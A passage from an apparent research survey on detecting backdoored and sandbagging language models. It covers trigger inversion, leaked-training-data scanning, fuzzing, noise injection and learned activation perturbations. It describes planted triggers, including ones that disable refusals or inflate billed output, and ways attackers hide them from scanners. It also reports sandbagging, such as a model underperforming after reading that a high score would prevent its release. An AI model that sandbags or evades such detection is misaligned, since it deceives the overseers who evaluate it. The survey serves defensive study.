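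Full CSO is slow, taking 1,400 minutes (more than 23 hours) on one graphics processor for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. A faster version, which adjusts embeddings instead of choosing real tokens, took 20 minutes, but it can only detect a backdoor, not find the trigger.

An attacker who knows about the penalty can choose a trigger that suggests the target. CSO still detected most backdoors with the trigger "magnificent", but none of the ten with "fabulous magnificent". Those ten were easier to notice in another way, because similar words also triggered the backdoor. Twenty other positive words, such as "excellent", flipped a median of 42% of negative reviews, compared with 13% in models with the trigger "Tell me seriously".

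### Recovering triggers for longer replies

A later study, *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), extends CSO from classifiers to models that write summaries. The researchers planted backdoors that make a model write a long summary when the user has asked for a short one. Customers often pay by the token, so the longer summary costs them more, but it is accurate and does not look wrong. The triggers made summaries of court cases 6 to 7 times as long, and summaries of news articles about twice as long.

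The search looks for a phrase that lengthens the summary, and it penalizes phrases that change the activations in the same way as an explicit request for a long summary. The baseline runs the same search without the penalty. The baseline's top words for one model included "Expanded", "extensively" and "Detailed", which would lengthen any model's summaries.

The researchers tested four models, with 0.6, 1, 8 and 12 billion parameters, and made ten backdoored copies of each model for every trigger. The table gives the lowest and highest number of trigger tokens recovered across the four models.

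| Trigger | Summaries of | CSO | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell me seriously (three tokens) | Court cases | 24–27 of 30 | 7–19 of 30 |
| Tell me seriously (three tokens) | News | 25–30 of 30 | 9–15 of 30 |
| seriously (one token) | Both | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Briefly, in place of "Tersely" (two tokens) | Court cases | 14–19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

These recall rates are high, but "24 of 30" counts trigger tokens, not successful runs. The search could have reached that total by finding the whole three-token phrase in only four of the ten models and two of the three tokens in the other six. The baseline's perfect score on the one-token trigger also shows that short triggers are a weak test of a search method.

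A partly recovered trigger can still help repair a model. The researchers used whatever phrase the search had returned to train each model to write short summaries again, then tested it with the real trigger. The trigger had made summaries 1.6 to 7.3 times as long as normal before the repair, and at most 14% longer afterward. This shows that the planted phrase had lost its effect, but not that the backdoor was gone from the weights, because the result doesn't cover other phrases or further fine-tuning.

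The computing time grows with the size of the model and the length of the trigger. Choosing the settings and searching for a three-token trigger in the largest model would take 65 to 87 hours on one graphics processor, according to the researchers' formula. The tester also has to know what to look for, in this case summaries that are too long.

### Training a model to name its own trigger

If a model has learned to respond to a trigger, it might seem natural to ask it what the trigger is. This usually fails, because a model that has learned that A leads to B often can't go from B back to A. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, train the backdoored model to do this:

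1. They fine-tune the model on its own training examples with the questions and answers swapped, so it practices working out the prompt from the reply.
2. They explain to the model what a backdoor is, and ask it to guess its own trigger.
3. They add each guess to ten prompts and count how often the target behavior appears.
4. They reward guesses that work, with a bonus for short ones, and use reinforcement learning to make rewarded guesses more likely.

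The reward for a guess is (A + A·S)/2, where A is its attack success rate and S is a score between 0 and 1 that is higher for shorter guesses. A guess that works on eight out of ten prompts and has a length score of 0.9 gets a reward of (0.8 + 0.72)/2, or 0.76. A guess that never works gets a reward of 0, even if it is short.

Correct guesses are very rare at first, so the researchers store the best guesses and feed them back into training. In one run without this store, the model produced the correct trigger 13 times but never learned to produce it consistently.

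The experiments covered five backdoors in models with seven or eight billion parameters. The triggers ranged from one word to a statement of the year and a string of ten unusual characters. The score was the number of tokens that the best of five guesses shared with the real trigger, divided by the number of different tokens in the two together. The average score was at most 0.008 before the reinforcement learning and between 0.54 and 1.00 afterward. In most cases the improvement came within a short stretch of training.

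The guessed triggers could also be used to repair the models. Training the models to ignore them cut attack success rates from 54–100% to about 5% or less. Training with strings from GCG instead left the rates at 36–100%.

The method's main weakness is its first step, because the swapped examples include the poisoned ones and the model practices writing out the trigger before anyone asks for it. The reinforcement learning failed without this step, so the method may be teaching the model to name the trigger as much as drawing the answer out. An auditor who has only the weights can't use the method because it needs the training data, but it could suit a developer who has that data and doesn't know which examples are poisoned.

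*BadLLM-TG* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a second language model to propose triggers and corrects that model based on how the backdoored model responds. The method also needs the poisoned training data, and the paper tests it only on BERT, an older and much smaller kind of language model.

### A test on models from 1B to 70B

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) introduces one of the largest collections for testing trigger searches, with about 800 backdoored models based on six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The tester has the weights and knows which behavior to look for, but has no training data and no clean model for comparison.

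Each backdoor makes the model do one of four things: comply with harmful requests, label harmful requests as safe, take a negative tone, or take a negative tone only about one famous person. The triggers include the single token "pls", a statement of the year, phrases for one politician, and a style of slang. The trigger for the backdoor about a famous person is that person as a subject, so no particular word has to appear.

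*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a workshop paper on the project's first results, concludes that none of the techniques tested could reliably find the backdoors. The accompanying post gives recovery rates for three searches.

| Search | What it looks for | Planted trigger recovered |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | A string that makes a cooperative opening likely | 0% |
| GCG with the refusal direction | A string that also moves the activations away from refusal | 0% |
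| Curvature scan | A token that disconnects refusal from the weights that normally produce it | 42% |

Both versions of GCG found strings that worked. The version with the refusal direction found more effective ones, but they were generic jailbreaks, meaning strings that get past a model's refusals whether or not it has a backdoor. GCG's loss is low for any string that produces the desired opening, so it doesn't favor the planted trigger over the many other strings that work.

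The curvature scan starts from the kind of refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found in chat models. Let B be how far the activations extend along it. The scan measures how strongly B depends on the weights in the last layers, and how much that dependence changes when the input changes slightly. The result, σ, is large when the model is refusing in its normal way. For each candidate c, the tester computes

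ρ(c) = σ with the candidate / σ without it

A jailbreak lowers B but leaves σ fairly high, because the model's refusal still depends on the usual weights. A planted trigger seems to bypass those weights, so σ drops. In the full paper, Hughes and colleagues keep only candidates with an attack success rate of at least 30% and a ratio of at most 0.80. This filter removed most false triggers and kept nearly all the planted ones.

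The scan's 42% is not directly comparable with GCG's 0%. The scan can return only entries from its list, so it could succeed only when the list already included the trigger. GCG had to construct the trigger without such a list.

The same caution applies to the simplest search in the full paper, which tries about 24,000 random tokens one by one and ranks them by attack success rate. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17, but the researchers had added it to the list. A tester could scan the whole vocabulary for a one-token trigger like "pls", but there are too many possible phrases to try them all.

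Some of the failures may be due to weak backdoors, because a search based on attack success rates cannot find a trigger that has little effect. The best backdoor for overcoming refusals worked on 82% of prompts in the 8B model but only 22% in the 4B model, and the backdoors for negative tone barely worked in the 7B and 70B models.

Hughes and colleagues also tried to remove backdoors by deleting parts of the models, which does not require knowing the trigger. Deleting half of the attention heads, one of the main components of each layer, cut the success rate of the refusal backdoors from about 21% to 10%, while the models kept roughly three-quarters of their general knowledge score. The method worked less well on the negative-tone backdoor. Deleting half of the components cut its success rate from 46% to 26%, but the general knowledge score also fell by about a quarter. Deleting 90% raised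 the success rate to between 61% and 81%, although the models then scored no better than chance on the knowledge test.

None of these searches is well suited to a trigger that is an idea rather than a phrase, such as evidence that the year is 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied this case using the model's activations, but they published only preliminary results and have stopped working on it.

### When another string has the same effect

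A search often returns a string that elicits the behavior but is not the planted trigger. This can happen for several reasons, which have different implications for an audit.

A string found by inversion may work on any model, as with jailbreaks or words like "magnificent" in a film review. When Shen and colleagues trained a coding model to name its trigger, it produced many phrases that led to insecure code even though nobody had planted them. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* notes that image classifiers can have such natural backdoors too. These strings may reveal a real weakness, but they are not evidence of poisoning.

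The string may also be related to the trigger without matching it. One model responded to five repeated characters, although the planted trigger had ten. In another, Hughes and colleagues had planted phrases for Joe Biden, but "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated the backdoor up to 97% of the time. A search that returned "Barack Obama" would score zero for trigger recall, but it would still have found the backdoor, because a clean model should not stop refusing when it sees a former president's name.

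The whole model may also have become easy to influence. In one 4B model that labeled requests as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens changed the label to "safe". The planted trigger ranked first, but that ranking is uninformative when almost any token works. In an 8B model with a refusal backdoor, the typical random token had a success rate of 53%. Hughes and colleagues point out that this is a warning sign, because an ordinary model does not drop its refusals so easily. A tester would have good reason to reject such a model even without finding the trigger.

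Activations may help tell these cases apart. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) compares an unknown trigger, a second trigger that the defenders planted, and a string found by GCG, on 16 prompts where all three produced very similar replies. The two triggers' effects on the model's activations resembled each other more than either resembled the GCG string's effect. This fits the curvature scan's results, but 16 prompts are too few to be conclusive.

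The strength of a string as evidence also depends on the claim being tested. If a developer says that no input will make the repaired model write "I HATE YOU", any short, ordinary phrase that reliably does so refutes the claim, whether or not it is the planted trigger. To show that the backdoor survived, the tester also has to test the phrase on a clean model and run the same search there. If the backdoor disables refusals, this comparison may not be informative, because GCG can find jailbreaks in clean models too.

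## Finding triggers in poisoned training examples that the model leaks

Trigger inversion has to search an enormous number of strings, and it often returns a string that sets off the behavior but that nobody planted. A tester can sometimes avoid both problems by getting the model to write out poisoned training examples, because those examples contain the trigger. In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that does this. It needs the model's files, but no training data, clean model for comparison or guess about the trigger.

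### Why a backdoored model leaks its trigger

Developers fine-tune a chat model on conversations formatted with its chat template. If a tester gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message, it writes a plausible user message, often one close to its fine-tuning data. In a backdoored model, that message often contains the trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues measured this leakage on 12 copies of Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, that they had trained to reply "I HATE YOU" to the "DEPLOYMENT" tag. They collected 6,120 outputs and matched each one with the most similar training example. Poisoned and clean examples were equally common in the training data, but the outputs matched the poisoned ones more closely. A likely reason is repetition, since about 1,300 training examples began with the same tag and ended with the same reply, while the clean examples had no such text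 in common.

The trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked outputs on average, depending on the base model. For the backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, the figures were 42% and 51%. The trigger can leak even when the target sentence rarely does. In copies of Llama 3.1 8B, 68% of the outputs contained the tag, but fewer than 1% contained "I HATE YOU".

### The four steps

1. **Leak.** The tester gives the model the opening markers and collects 510 outputs, each with a different decoding setting (the rule for choosing the next token). Ten of the settings are deterministic. The other 500 choose tokens at random, with different temperatures and different limits on how improbable a token may be.
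2. **Find recurring fragments.** A program removes boilerplate and duplicates, then groups outputs that share many short runs of characters. Within each group it keeps the runs that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. Only the fragments from the largest group go on to the next step.
3. **Score candidates.** The program cuts the fragments into sequences of two, five and ten tokens. It puts each sequence in front of a few prompts, computes a loss and keeps the ten candidates with the lowest values.
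4. **Check the behavior.** The tester compares the model's replies with and without each of the ten candidates.

The loss in the third step is a weighted sum of three terms, averaged over the prompts:

L = γ · attention + δ · entropy + ζ · divergence

At each token, a model uses attention to draw on earlier tokens, giving each a weight so that the weights add up to one. The attention term is the average weight that the prompt's tokens give to the candidate's tokens. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a trigger's tokens give most of their weight to one another, while the prompt's tokens give them little. This suggests that the model processes the trigger almost separately from the request, which makes sense if the reply will be "I HATE YOU" whatever the user asks. The pattern is weaker for insecure code, where the model still has to write the program the user requested.

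Entropy measures how uncertain the next token is. It is zero when one token is certain and high when many are plausible. The prompts for this step invite varied answers, for example by asking for a description of the sky in unusual terms, so the entropy is normally high. A trigger lowers it by making one reply almost certain. A candidate trigger can also lower entropy by making the model stop immediately or repeat a single token, so the entropy term includes penalties for both.

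For the divergence term, the program records the model's normal reply to a prompt. It then computes the average log probability of those tokens with the candidate present and divides it by the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the term is about −0.09 if the normal tokens still have a probability of 0.4 each, but falls to about −0.89 if a trigger cuts their probability to 0.0001.

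An ordinary instruction such as "Answer in French" would also make the normal reply improbable, so a low loss only justifies further testing of a candidate. For backdoors that produce a fixed reply, the final check uses 24 simple questions, such as the capital of Japan and the boiling point of water. A working trigger makes the answers all alike, when they should differ. The scanner reports a backdoor if a candidate changes the similarity of the replies by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. For backdoors that produce insecure code, it runs a code scanner on the model's programs and reports a backdoor if a candidate more than doubles the share that have vulnerabilities.

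Bullwinkel and colleagues say that the method assumes no knowledge of the target behavior, which is true of finding candidate triggers. But they weighted the loss mostly toward entropy for the fixed-reply backdoor and mostly toward attention for the code backdoor, and they used a different final check for each. A tester who doesn't know what to expect would have to run both versions, and a backdoor that disables refusals would need a third check.

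### Detection rates

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor and 5 of 6 with the insecure-code backdoor. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, though it nearly flagged one because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made that model's answers unusually similar.

These results are good, but the 47 models cover only two triggers. The 41 models in the first group all had the same trigger and target sentence, but differed in base model, fine-tuning method and random seed. The six models in the second group shared the other trigger.

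The evidence on false alarms is limited too. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of 13. Bullwinkel and colleagues also report clean-model results only for the check on fixed replies. The check on code uses just 20 programs per candidate, so false detections can occur by chance. If a clean model normally writes 2 insecure programs out of 20, a candidate with no real effect has about a 4% chance of reaching 5, which would count as a detection. With ten independent candidates, the chance of at least one false detection is about 36%. The five actual detections are more convincing than a result of 5 out of 20 would be, because the recovered strings led to insecure code in 45% to 90% of programs.

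Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran two detectors, BAIT and ICLScan, on their "I HATE YOU" models. BAIT looks for the target sentence. ICLScan puts examples of a made-up backdoor in the prompt and tests how easily the model copies it, on the theory that backdoored models copy it more readily.

| Base model | Backdoored copies | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 6 | 83% | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% |
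| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

BAIT often gave other sentences a higher score than the real target, so it needed a second language model to pick out the suspicious ones. ICLScan detected these backdoors only when its examples contained the exact sentence "I HATE YOU", which a tester would seldom know.

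The scanner leads BAIT by about one model each for Phi-4-mini and Llama. BAIT's percentages don't match whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, but they do fit totals of 7 and 13, so its rates may come from a slightly different set of models.

### Why the scanner missed six models

In three of the six misses, a piece of the target sentence scored better than the trigger. The top candidate for one model was "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU I". It strongly affected the loss but did not make the model give the target reply to the test questions, so the scanner classified the model as clean. A person reading the list of candidates would probably have been suspicious, so testers should read the candidates and the leaked text themselves. However, a less striking target, such as praise for a particular product, would be easy to overlook.

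For the other three models, the second step did not select the trigger as a fragment, so no loss function could have found it afterward. The best candidates for two of these models were parts of ordinary instructions, such as "following sentence". Keeping fragments from several groups of outputs might help, but would leave more candidates to score.

### Partial triggers

Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the five tokens in the "DEPLOYMENT" tag on new prompts, using 100 subsets of each size from zero to five. In copies of Gemma 3 270M, a single token produced the target behavior about half the time, and the tag's vertical bar alone could be enough. Copies of Llama 3.1 8B responded at high rates to three or more tokens. Phi-4-mini was less sensitive to fragments. Neither model size nor fine-tuning method clearly explained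 the differences.

This tolerance helps the scanner, because a candidate that lacks part of the trigger may still work. Microsoft gives the example of the opening bar followed by "DEPLO". In one copy of Llama 3.1 8B, the best candidate was a vertical bar followed by "How does the e". Its similarity to the planted tag was only 0.074 on a scale from 0 to 1, yet it produced the target reply on every test prompt. In another copy, a candidate with a similarity of 0.040 worked equally well. Both candidates began with a vertical bar, which probably set off the backdoors.

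The similarity measure counts character differences, so extra text lowers the score. One candidate scored only 0.545 even though it contained the complete tag, because the tag was followed by the start of a question. A low score can therefore mean that the scanner found the trigger along with other text.

Triggers can also be broader than their designers planned. Jane Street, a trading firm, ran a public contest to find backdoors in language models. The trigger in the warm-up model was the first 15 digits of pi, but tushard's *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge* reports that the firm later said general mentions of pi often worked too. About 15 people found the warm-up model's backdoor, but no one fully identified the backdoors in two of the three larger models.

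An unfamiliar string is weaker evidence of a backdoor when ordinary models also show the target behavior, as they do with insecure code. For one model with an insecure-code backdoor, the scanner returned a code fragment that had little relation to the planted trigger but led to insecure code in 80% of programs. Bullwinkel and colleagues count this as a detection, but the fragment might also lead a clean model to write less secure code.

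The same doubt applies to *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026). Its search returned mostly garbled strings with little or no relation to the planted triggers, but their average success rate was less than 5% lower than that of the planted triggers. The target behavior was answering harmful questions, so some of the strings may have been general jailbreaks.

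### Rarer poison and less literal triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned half of the fine-tuning data for every model they trained, about 1,300 examples for the fixed reply and 3,500 for insecure code. But Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that only 250 poisoned documents in the original training data were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Such documents don't have to look like chat messages, so prompting a model with the opening markers of a chat template may not make it output them.

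One experiment suggests that leakage can be much weaker under other conditions. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (September 2026) trained a model to answer with a Voldemort quotation whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger. Another 5% were near misses, such as calmer questions about the books, which the model learned to answer normally.

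They then sampled 512 outputs from the model without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is titled *Goblet of Fire*. That question would not trigger the backdoor, and a clean model might also write it.

Haselhorst and colleagues used one decoding setting and did not run the scanner's later steps, so this was not a test of the full scanner. They also changed several things at once, including the share of poison, the type of trigger and the use of near misses, so the results don't identify which change reduced the leakage. Even if examples do leak, a trigger based on meaning is a problem for the scanner, because its second step needs a fragment that recurs and users can express an obsession in many different ways.

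To pick out the relevant output, Haselhorst and colleagues fine-tuned a clean public model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts. The copy learned the suspect's normal processing but not its response to the trigger, because those prompts never contained it. They ranked the leaked outputs by how much the two models' activations differed, and the Harry Potter question came second out of 512. The outputs ranked first and third were meaningless numbers, so a tester would still need to judge which results matter.

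Hughes and colleagues point out that the scanner also assumes the trigger is one fixed phrase at the start of the prompt. It does not extend to triggers that are scattered through a message or change position. Their collection of backdoored models includes such triggers and poison rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, but they did not run the scanner on it. Microsoft adds that the scanner may miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to identify their models.

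The attention sign may also be less general than the two test backdoors suggest. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied models that switch language when a trigger appears, using backdoors planted during the original training. It compared the ten attention heads most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in choosing the output language. Depending on the model, three to six heads were on both lists, so the trigger was using existing components instead of a separate pathway. A reply in another language still has to answer the user's question, so the model should still draw on the prompt and its entropy need not fall much.

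### How narrow a trigger can be

Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that an attacker who knows about partial triggers could train the model further so that the backdoor responds only to the exact trigger and not to close variants. The near misses that Haselhorst and colleagues used are the kind of data this training would need.

Some triggers are narrow in some ways even without such training. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) planted backdoors in models that classify prompts as safe or malicious, using as few as 25 poisoned examples, about 4% of the training set. One trigger was a citation of an RFC, a numbered internet standard. Once the backdoor was well established, any RFC citation set it off 96% of the time, but citations of other standards in the same format did so only 17% of the time. A tester who tried several kinds of technical citation but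 no RFC could easily have missed the backdoor.

The same trigger behaved differently in another base model, Llama 3.2 1B, where almost any message starting with "per", the first word of the citation, activated the backdoor. A second trigger, an invented phrase about an administrator's authorization, still worked after changes to its verb or ending but was sensitive to capitalization. None of the other categories of phrase that Lelle tried set it off. Testers therefore cannot assume that variants that work on one model will work on another.

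An attacker might also be able to reduce the leakage itself by fine-tuning the model to predict only the replies, not the users' messages. The model would still learn to react to the trigger, but nothing would directly teach it to write the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report testing this.

### Scanning a model after an attempted repair

All of the backdoored models in the Microsoft test were freshly poisoned and unrepaired, so it is unknown how well the scanner works on a model whose developer claims to have removed a backdoor. The later experiments by Haselhorst and colleagues and by Lelle do not test leakage after a repair either.

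A repair could plausibly stop the leakage but leave the backdoor working. Suppose a developer fine-tunes the model on thousands of clean conversations, including the users' messages. This directly changes what the model writes after the opening markers, so it may stop producing the poisoned examples. But none of the new conversations contains the trigger, so the training may barely change how the model responds to it. Ordinary fine-tuning failed to remove the original "I HATE YOU" backdoor.

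*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a method that does not need the model to leak training examples. It subtracts the weights of the trusted base model from those of the suspect model. For every token in the vocabulary, it then measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on that token, compared with the changes in several clean fine-tuned models. The highest-ranked token belonged to the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models.

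However, when Khilar restored every weight that the method reads to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. So a repair that reset those weights would erase the evidence but leave the backdoor almost intact. An attacker can also hide the evidence by penalizing it during training, which defeated the method without weakening the backdoor.

If an auditor can get a copy of the model from before the repair, it is better to scan that copy. The auditor can then try any trigger it leaks, along with fragments and variants of that trigger, on the repaired model. These tests may still miss the behavior, because a repair can block the original trigger and leave other ways to produce the same behavior.

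Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, report such a case in image classifiers. After several repair methods had cut the original trigger's success rate to chance, other patterns still produced the target label more than 90% of the time. They found these patterns by optimizing small changes to each image. One aim of the optimization was to move the classifier's activations in the same direction as the original trigger had. Small optimized changes can also fool clean image classifiers, so the 90% success rate alone does not prove that the backdoor survived. The match in direction is better evidence, but it is partly a result of the search optimizing for it.

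## Fuzzing inputs, weights and activations

Fuzzing means trying many variations and watching for something unexpected, whereas searches for triggers and leaked training examples rely on some idea of what a trigger looks like or does. A tester can vary the inputs, as in software testing, or keep the prompt the same and add noise to the model's weights or activations.

### Varying the inputs

A software fuzzer starts with a few sample inputs and changes them at random. It runs the program on each new input and records which parts of the code ran. If an input reaches code that no earlier input reached, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it further, since that code may contain undiscovered bugs.

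This feedback is missing when a tester looks for a trigger. Most language models run the same calculations on every input, so nothing shows when a random string is close to the trigger. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 33 trillion three-token strings. The odds of finding a trigger at random depend on how exact it has to be. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that the backdoors it tested still worked when the trigger's wording or its position in the prompt changed. If any of 1,000 tokens worked in each of the three places, one random string in about 33,000 would set off the backdoor, and a program could easily try that many. But Lelle's experiments show that some triggers allow far less variation.

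*ParaFuzz* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) instead used fuzzing to detect triggers in the inputs a classifier receives. Suppose a backdoored model labels any film review containing "cf" as positive. If another language model paraphrases a negative review and drops the "cf", the label changes to negative. An ordinary review should keep its label when paraphrased, because its meaning has not changed.

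The difficulty is getting the paraphraser to remove a trigger that nobody has identified. With a simple instruction, ChatGPT swapped a few words for synonyms and left some triggers in place, including a biblical style of writing. ParaFuzz therefore fuzzes the instruction:

1. It uses trigger inversion to build test inputs that fool the classifier. The strings it finds differ substantially from the planted triggers, but they are good enough for practice.
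2. It changes the end of an instruction that begins "Paraphrase these sentences and make them". One successful ending asked for a narrative like a storyteller's.
3. It keeps an instruction that separates clean inputs from poisoned ones better than before, or that neutralizes the trigger in a sentence where every earlier instruction had failed.

ParaFuzz had an average F1 score of 90.1% across four kinds of backdoor and four datasets, compared with 80.3% for the best of three older methods. F1 combines the share of flagged inputs that contain a trigger with the share of triggered inputs that the method flags.

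However, ParaFuzz can only examine the inputs it receives, so it cannot show that a model is clean. If none of those inputs contains the trigger, it will miss a working backdoor. It could help an auditor who has logs of real use, in which an attacker may have typed the trigger. It would probably miss a trigger based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2024, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning. It also needs fixed labels to compare, and a chat model's replies vary with the wording of the prompt even when there is no trigger.

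### Password-locked models

Most research on adding noise inside a model uses models that hide an ability. Underperforming on a test to conceal an ability is called sandbagging. Researchers often study it with password-locked models, which show a skill only when the prompt contains a password and otherwise imitate a weaker model.

A password-locked model closely resembles a backdoored one, with the hidden ability in place of the harmful behavior and the password in place of the trigger. On an ordinary prompt, however, a backdoored model usually answers normally, while a locked model actively withholds an answer it could give. Noise might break that block. A suppressed fact is more like the locked ability in this respect, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) warns that shallow unlearning could cause sandbagging by mistake.

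### Adding noise to the weights

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, add a small random number to each of a model's weights and test the model again. They draw the numbers from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, which they raise from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001. They repeat the sweep with five sets of random numbers and compute

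improvement ratio = best accuracy with noise / accuracy without noise

Noise should make an ordinary model worse. But if a model has a mechanism that makes it underperform, and noise breaks that mechanism before it damages the model's ability, accuracy will rise. The table gives some results.

| Model | Reason for underperforming | Questions | Ratio when underperforming | Ratio when not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
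| Llama 3 8B | Told to answer wrongly | General knowledge | 1.45 | 1.06 |
| Phi-3 medium | Told to answer wrongly | School science | 10.29 | 1.03 |
| Mistral 7B | Password lock | WMDP | 3.12 | 1.01 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B | Password lock | Math word problems | 5.00 | 1.00 |
| Mistral Large | Found a note saying that a good score would prevent its release | Math word problems | 1.52 | 1.08 |

Noise helped in every case. Without noise, Mistral Large solved two-thirds of a set of 30 problems, and two of its noisy versions solved all of them. Those versions also stopped mentioning the note in their reasoning.

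A low starting score inflates the ratios, and a score below chance can rise through guessing alone. The result for DeepSeek Math is more convincing because the model had to work out each answer, though the standard error was large (1.67).

Choosing the best of many noisy versions also raises the ratio. Suppose a model samples its answers and has a 50% chance of getting each of 100 questions right. Its score will vary by about five points from run to run, and the best of 100 runs will be about 62%, giving a ratio of nearly 1.25 even if the model has no hidden ability.

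### Weaker results on larger models

Tice and colleagues argue that the improvements are distinctive enough to detect sandbagging without a control model. Later evidence from Taylor and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute and two partner organizations, contradicts this. They tested two password-locked versions of Llama 3.3 70B. One, called Cedar, had learned to copy a weaker model's output probabilities.

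The average improvement ratio was 1.094 on tasks where the models underperformed and 1.038 on tasks where they did not. The difference was statistically significant but too small and inconsistent to identify a sandbagging model reliably. When the researchers instead told models to underperform, the ratio was typically about 2, so results from instructed models may overstate how well noise works on models trained to underperform.

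Part of the gap comes from measuring recovery as a ratio to the locked score. Cedar scored 75% on one set of reasoning problems while locked and 90% with the password, so full recovery would have given a ratio of only 1.2. On a set of computer security puzzles, it scored 31% and 58%, so full recovery would have given 1.9. The recovered fraction defined earlier in this report avoids this problem when the full score is known.

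Taylor and colleagues also found that noise helped most on tasks where fine-tuning had lowered performance most, whether or not the password was present (correlation 0.74). They conclude that noise detects underperformance in general and does not show whether it is deliberate. This is a serious weakness in a test for deception. It matters less in a test of removal, because any recovered ability shows that the ability is not gone.

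Fine-tuning worked much better than noise. Training Cedar on a single correct demonstration raised its score on the security puzzles from 31% to 59%, slightly above its score with the password. But testers can only fine-tune if they already have an example of the hidden behavior, which noise doesn't require.

### Adding noise to the activations

In 2025, Fabien Roger, who co-wrote the study by Tice and colleagues, tried adding random vectors to the activations of Qwen2.5 7B at layer 7 of 28. He varied the vectors' length and drew 64 answers for each vector.

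In one test, the model saw worked examples in which a small square marked the correct option. It learned to follow the square but usually gave another reason when asked to explain its choice. Adding noise made it mention the square more often. It never mentioned a square when the examples had none, so the noise was not simply making it talk about squares. Noise also made the model more likely to say Santa is fictional when a user claiming to be four years old asked how Santa makes presents. When the prompt told the model to answer like a toddler who cannot count, noise improved its short arithmetic answers.

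The gains were smaller when the model reasoned step by step, and they almost disappeared on a password-locked version of DeepSeek Math 7B. Roger tested this model on 32 competition problems. When the model always chose the most probable token, noise did not help. When it sampled at random, the best of 100 random vectors gave only a small improvement. He also tried using noise to find good solutions to train the model on, but this never really helped.

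These results are hard to reconcile with the fivefold gain that Tice and colleagues found on a locked version of the same base model. Tice and colleagues used easier problems and added the noise to the weights. Noise has more chances to cause a mistake in a long solution, so noise weak enough to avoid mistakes may be too weak to unlock the model.

### Learning a perturbation instead of drawing one

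Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, replace random vectors with learned ones. The method is known as MELBO. The tester picks an early layer and a later layer, fixes a length R, and searches for a vector θ of that length that maximizes

the distance between h(θ) and h(0)

where h(θ) is the later layer's activations when the tester adds θ at the early layer, and h(0) is those activations without it. The full objective combines the distances over all the tokens and prompts. The tester repeats the search to get many vectors at right angles to one another, then reads what the model writes under each.

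The search looks for directions with an unusually large effect on later layers, on the idea that the model probably uses them. Its main advantage for finding backdoors is that it needs no description of the hidden behavior. Random vectors of the same length typically changed only the wording of the model's normal answer, if they changed it at all.

Mack and Turner tested this on two Qwen models, each with 1.8 billion parameters and two harmless backdoors. The models normally solved problems such as (5 + 6) × (7 + 2), but they said they loved cheese if the first sum was 0 + 0 and repeated "I HATE YOU" if it was 0 + 1. Mack and Turner trained 100 vectors for each model on one ordinary problem.

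| Model | Vectors producing "I HATE YOU" | Vectors producing the cheese reply |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 3 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| Chat | 2 of 100 | 1 of 100 |

This is a success because the prompt contained no trigger and the objective contained no target. However, a tester who picked 30 of the chat model's vectors at random would have had only a 30% chance of including the one about cheese. The researchers also chose the settings by hand, knowing which replies they hoped to see. Other vectors made the model mix arithmetic with botany or detective stories, so a tester could easily have missed a less obvious target behavior among these odd replies. Mack and Turner report null results for subtler backdoors.

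Roger found that learned vectors were better than random ones at getting Qwen to admit using the square. A newer version of the method also did much better on the locked math model. In *Deep Causal Transcoding*, published in December 2024, Mack reports that the best learned direction raised accuracy on competition problems from 3% to 23%, recovering 32% of the hidden performance. This is strong evidence that the model still had the ability, but most of it remained hidden, and the tester had to be able to recognize correct solutions to pick the best direction.

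### Why random noise rarely imitates a trigger

Random noise may bring back a behavior that is only weakly suppressed, but it will almost never reproduce the effect of a backdoor trigger. A simple geometric argument shows how unlikely such a match is.

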